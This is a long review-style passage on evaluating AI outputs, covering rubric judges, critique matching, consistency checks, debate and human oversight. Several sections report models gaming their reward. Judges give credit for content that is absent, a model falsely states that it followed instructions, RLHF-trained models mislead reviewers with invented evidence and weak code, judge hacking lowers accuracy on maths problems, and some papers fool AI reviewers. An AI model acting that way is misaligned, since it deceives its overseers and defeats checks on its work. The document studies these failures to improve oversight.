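A rubric can't penalise a fault its author didn't think of. Suppose the rubric for the coffee-machine company's plan covers demand, prices and factory capacity, but not safety rules in the new market. A plan for selling machines that are illegal there could get full marks, and a plan that mentioned the problem would get no credit for it.

Models seem poor at foreseeing such faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing a useful list of pitfalls requires human intuition and knowledge of the field.

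Many systems write criteria by comparing good and bad sample answers. Liu and Wang point out that this can miss a requirement that all the samples meet or all of them break. If every sample plan ignores safety rules, for example, comparing the plans won't reveal that those rules matter. Liu and Wang's model writes its criteria from the task alone. When they trained it further to help the judge pick the answers people preferred, the judge's choices improved, but the model's criteria agreed less with those of experts. Criteria can therefore help a judge pick the preferred answer without listing the right requirements.

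Experts may also apply criteria they have never written down. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover these criteria from comments in the margins of drafts. A model wrote a rubric that would explain the comments, used it to predict a reviewer's comment on a passage, and revised the rubric where the prediction was wrong. A judge model scored the match between predicted and actual comments from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the final one.

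Most of this gain came from artificial data. Only two tasks used comments from real reviews, and their scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. In the other seven tasks, a model had created the comments from an existing rubric, and the average score rose from 2.2 to 4.6. Recovering a rubric from comments is easier when a rubric was used to write them. The models were also shown which passage to comment on, so the test didn't measure whether they could find the problem.

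### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a complete rubric depends on the judge model that applies it. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on HealthBench questions with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. Under the rubric, the answer should ask where the patient lives. The model wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

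To test how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore had some effect, but usually didn't change the verdict.

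To address this, they have the judge give three scores for each criterion and count only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. They also have a small model answer multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's answer, to check whether it contains the facts. Together with a procedure that rewrites vague criteria during training, these methods raised accuracy on a medical question test by 6 to 20 points compared with an unchanging judge.

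Liu and Wang saw a related failure when they trained a model using the most accurate of the competing rubric-based judges. The model learned to state that it had followed the instructions, but it did worse than before on a test of whether it had followed them.

### Comparing a model's critique with a person's

Like the critics of code and proofs, a judge that compares two answers can be right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution. The judge praised the structure of the account it chose and called both factually correct, while the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other. By the study's measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

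The researchers therefore also reward the judge for making the same criticisms as a person. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and counts the matches. The overlap, called F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × matching points / (model's points + person's points).

Suppose the person made three points:

| Model's critique | Matching points | Precision | Recall | F1 |
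|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points | 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |
| Ten points | 3 | 30% | 100% | 0.46 |

The judge earns a bonus if it chooses the right answer and its critique has an F1 above 0.5, so only the first critique qualifies. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to produce far too many criticisms. After long training with F1, it began repeating criticisms, so the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

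A critique is much easier to check when there is a human critique to compare it with. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time when it compared a critique's main points with those of a human critique, but only 49% of the time when they asked it directly whether a critique was correct.

Few collections of answers come with human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for answers without them. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The study reports the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The judge's critiques also became more useful for revising answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them on a coding test, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained without the bonus.

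Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in a human critique. They turn it into a list of key points and label each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the model's critique:

score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

A model scores higher if it omits a point than if it misstates it. With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the model had omitted the incorrect point, the score would have been 4/6, or 0.67.

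Another model learned from 12,000 human critiques to write lists of key points for 48,000 examples that had none. Rewarding only correct choices gave one judge an average accuracy of 65.9% and a larger judge 67.4%. The method raised these to 69.2% and 70.3%. It also left 17% of the larger judge's correct choices with an unreliable critique, compared with 26% without the score for key points.

Wang and colleagues' formula penalises every point that the person didn't make, including valid ones. Li and colleagues' formula leaves out points that aren't on the list, so a critic can invent a fault without lowering its score. Neither formula rewards a critic for finding a real fault that the person missed.

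Wang and colleagues say their method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks, which lack the human critiques or checkable results it relies on. They also warn that critiques from one population may not suit another. A company could pay an expert to critique its market-entry plan, but a second expert might well raise different points, given how little the 16 managers agreed on business advice.

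### Finding contradictions

A contradiction shows that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to test models on forecasts, legal decisions and chess. Their simplest rule for forecasts is

chance that an event happens + chance that it doesn't = 100%.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the largest seller of coffee machines will cut its prices by next summer. When asked separately, it gives a 55% chance that the seller won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one forecast must be wrong, although the sum doesn't show which.

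Another rule, Bayes' rule, uses the fact that there are two ways to calculate the chance that both A and B happen:

chance of A if B happens × chance of B = chance of B if A happens × chance of A.

The table shows how often two older models broke each rule badly, which the researchers defined as a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
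| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals change in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but would have granted it on a worse one. In one of them, it would have granted bail only after the researchers added a felony. An extra felony can't be a reason to grant bail, though people may disagree about whether that suspect deserved it.

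Strong models also contradict themselves, though less often. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, sometimes drastically changed its estimate of a player's winning chances when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which should make no difference. A search designed to find such failures found up to nine times more of them than random testing did.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026) checks a whole set of forecasts at once. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, then looks for a combination of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives probabilities of 60% and 55% to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, a trader could sell both bets for $1.15 and pay out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 15 cents. Contradictions were more common among forecasts with many logical connections,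 even for models that did well on simpler sets. Simple checks may no longer find much, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them.

A contradiction between two forecasts doesn't show which one to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes deciding by the evidence and reasoning behind each. If the 60% forecast comes with evidence of the seller's recent price cuts elsewhere and the other comes with no evidence, the company has a reason to trust the first.

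### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

A model that answered 50% to every question would pass three of the four checks in the table. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 100%, rewording would change nothing, and both sides of Bayes' rule would equal 25%. Similarly, a model that refused bail to everyone would never favour a suspect with a worse record. A model that is consistently wrong about price wars would also pass a check that repeatedly requests the same recommendation.

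Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and training on actual outcomes made forecasts more consistent even though that wasn't the goal. But the connection may weaken if developers reward consistency directly, because a model can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

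Correcting one kind of contradiction may leave others in place. Fluri and colleagues reduced GPT-4's violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9% by having it consider each question together with its opposite, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), repeatedly adjusting a model's forecasts to fit the first rule cut violations of that rule from 43% to 9%. Adjusting the forecasts to agree across rewordings of a question left that figure at 44%. Both adjustments reduced violations of another rule, about events that imply each other.

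### How the three methods compare

| | Rubric | Human critique | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it catches | Faults on the list | Faults like those people pointed out | Answers that can't all be right |
| Errors it misses | Faults that the author didn't foresee | Faults that the critics overlooked | Mistakes that fit together |
| Main cost | Criteria for each task, and a judge to apply them | People's time, and a model to compare critiques | Several answers to related questions |
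| Failure under training | Answers that only seem to meet the criteria | Too many criticisms, or repeated ones | Safe answers, such as 50% for everything |

Researchers observed the first two training failures in experiments, while the third is a prediction from the rules. Consistency checks take the least work where the rules are simple arithmetic, but they need logically connected answers. A business plan may contain only a few of these, so someone has to think of further questions. Human critiques take the most work at first, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that a few thousand can help with many more examples.

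The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, a rubric could require the market-entry plan to discuss a price war, and a consistency check could then test whether the plan's sales forecast fits the probability it gives to a price war. But the first two methods usually rely on a judge model, and people need some way to choose that model.

### Choosing a judge without an answer key

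DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to narrow down the candidates before asking experts to grade anything. They tried it on a model that coaches dental hygiene students, using five judge models, three that could run on the researchers' own computers and two commercial ones. Their procedure asks:

1. What should the judges measure, and could ordinary code measure some of it instead?
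2. Are any scores missing, duplicated or always the same?
3. Do the local judges agree with the commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agree with each other?
4. Does a judge favour models from its own family?
5. Would a different judge lead to a different choice of coach?
6. Do the judges agree with experts who haven't seen their scores?

Two of the three local judges passed the third step on six of seven measures. The procedure also exposed problems that average scores had hidden. One of the two candidate coaches had led in 29 of 35 comparisons, partly because some of the other coach's answers had been cut off. One commercial judge flagged invented facts that no other judge noticed.

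The third step is easier to pass with little data, because a judge passes unless the researchers can detect a difference. All five judges could also share a mistake about gum disease. Only the sixth step could reveal that, and DeShong and colleagues haven't carried it out yet.

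## Does a critique help a reader who cannot check it?

A programmer who doubts a critic's complaint can run the code, but the owner of the coffee-machine company has no similar test. The adviser's plan assumes that the largest seller won't cut its prices, and a critic objects that it probably will. The owner has to choose between them while knowing less about the market than either.

A reader who cannot check a critique may accept it because it is right or only because it is well written. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and helped contractors review code, but those readers could compare the critique with the original text or test the program.

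### Two models and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than either model picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, and has to consider only this line of argument rather than every possible destination.

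The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is provable for some questions. Suppose a model gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, so the opponent picks a false one and asks the model to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

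Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check one model's answer to any problem in the class NP, such as a sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is believed by most computer scientists to be much larger. Unlike the argument about primes, which ends in a number the judge can test, an argument about the largest seller may end in two conflicting forecasts.

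### When only the debaters have the text

The first strong results came from questions about science-fiction stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. A program checked whether each of the debaters' quotations came from the text.

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" compared debate with a single adviser, whom the judge could question but who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with an adviser and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

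Debate may have worked here mainly because it brought out passages the judge hadn't seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on nine tasks, most of which had no hidden text. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

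An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for comparison. When the researchers let the adviser choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### Contested and unfamiliar facts

People often have an opinion before they read a critique. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The models had sources to cite, so they still had some information the participants lacked.

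*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by giving the debaters no hidden text. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, simply knew more than most people about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic airliners.

The table shows how often human judges were right without help and after each kind of help:

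| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: hidden stories | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues: unfamiliar subjects | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The last result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may come from people guessing again. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other group about 80, so the final difference of nine points could easily be due to chance.

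The COVID-19 experiment has more data and shows the effect of a single adviser. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, about half switched to the wrong answer. When they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, three-quarters corrected themselves. People were therefore more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one, even with nobody arguing against the adviser, but the difference was too small to make the adviser useful overall.

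Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than hearing from one adviser did. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing from the adviser, on a scale where lower is better and always reporting 50% confidence scores 0.25. For people with sceptical views, though, debate's lead over the adviser in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

Debate helped model judges less reliably. In the experiments on unfamiliar subjects, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. A small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

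*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. The adviser chose its own answer, which makes the comparison fairer. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

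In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But if these differences do explain the results, a critique would probably not help the owner of the coffee-machine company. The critic may well have more relevant knowledge than the owner, but the owner has no good way to check its main complaint.

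### More convincing without being more correct

Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, but in ordinary conversation the number of claims may matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and people try to change thousands of participants' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

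The AI wrote much more and much faster, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

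These conversations had no opponent to challenge the false claims, so they don't show that debate would fail. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a company may act on a critique the same week, and a critic that lists twenty risks may seem more convincing than one that explains the most serious risk.

Training on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For example, a model earned the reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs tended to write only a few simple tests of their own.

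After training, reviewers approved the programs 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. In one experiment with texts, reviewers accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

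The reviewers could read the text or run the program, but had only three minutes for a question and ten for a program. A reader who can't check at all would presumably do worse. The models were small even for 2024, so the study shows that ordinary training can have this effect but doesn't show how often it does in current models.

### Writing to please the critic

A model can also learn to satisfy an AI judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics problems. A judge model saw each solution but not the correct answer, and its approval was the only reward. The table shows what happened to a model with half a billion parameters under three judges from the same family:

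| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training the same model with an answer key left its accuracy at about 32%, so the judges caused the drops in accuracy. The strongest judge was harder to fool but still made mistakes, such as accepting a neat solution in which a slightly larger model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

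A critic can slow this down. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

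Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, then fell as the model learned what the judge would accept. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though the researchers warn that the limit can leave too little room for a complicated objection.

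### Papers that fool AI reviewers

If an AI reviewer helps decide what gets published, authors have the same incentive as a model in training to produce whatever the reviewer will accept. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes tests in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers up to 82% of the time. That rate is for the most successful attack tested and was not observed at a real conference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that attempts to manipulate AI reviewers have already appeared in public manuscripts. Some reviewer models are highly vulnerable, while others are much more resistant.

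Honest authors can also gain from writing for the reviewer. The same survey describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. Part of that increase may be deserved, since a clearer paper is a better one, but the increase is a problem if the score is supposed to measure whether the results are sound.

A paper can mislead a reviewer unintentionally. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites Beel and colleagues' study of AI-run research. In that study, five of twelve experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The audit by Luo and colleagues showed that such failures can be hard to notice without the workflow records.

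### Giving the reader something to check

Short critiques that quote the work make checking easier. In the experiments with hidden stories, the judges were told to trust only quotations that the program had confirmed. Such a program can show that a contract contains certain words, but the reader still has to decide whether they support the complaint. A short exchange may be nearly as useful as a long one, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further replies made no measurable difference.

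A critic's evidence can help a reader more than its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Using human majority votes for the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

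Also showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. An earlier review, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), found that explanations of an AI's advice rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either did alone. The exceptions were explanations that let people verify the answer.

As Jain and colleagues' participants gained practice, the search results stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help began to reduce it. Looking things up can also give false reassurance. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

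Recchia and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. This helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. They also reanalysed an experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who asked the chatbot more than one thing were less likely to be right. People with the chatbot may therefore have done better partly because they answered what they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to everything else.

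Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points when the model was right but only 5.3 points when the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

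### Confidence and second opinions

A critic could attach a confidence level to each complaint so that readers know which ones to investigate. This worked for Jain and colleagues, who measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. But Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. Passing its least confident answers to people raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

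Readers' confidence may be a better guide. Across the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% when they put their confidence at 75 or more. A company could act on the complaints its managers feel sure about and investigate the rest, although at that rate about a quarter of their confident judgments would still be wrong.

Asking several readers could also help. In one study, researchers combined people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having people discuss the debate didn't help further.

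Several AI judges help less than independent judges would, because they often make the same mistakes. If each of seven judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors a single model made when it judged repeatedly, where 1 means identical errors. Errors were still correlated when the judges came from different model families.

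In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer to 82 of 83 questions that another kind of grading model had confidently got wrong. Some of those answers may be right and the human labels wrong, as in the audit of fact-checking benchmarks. But no panel clearly beat its best single member.

Discussion between AI judges can favour the wrong side. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true belief about a subject and others a false one. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

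Several critics can find more problems than one, as Litvak's combined reviewers did, but their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is sound. If three critics all expect the largest seller to keep its prices, the owner should be barely more reassured than if only one did.
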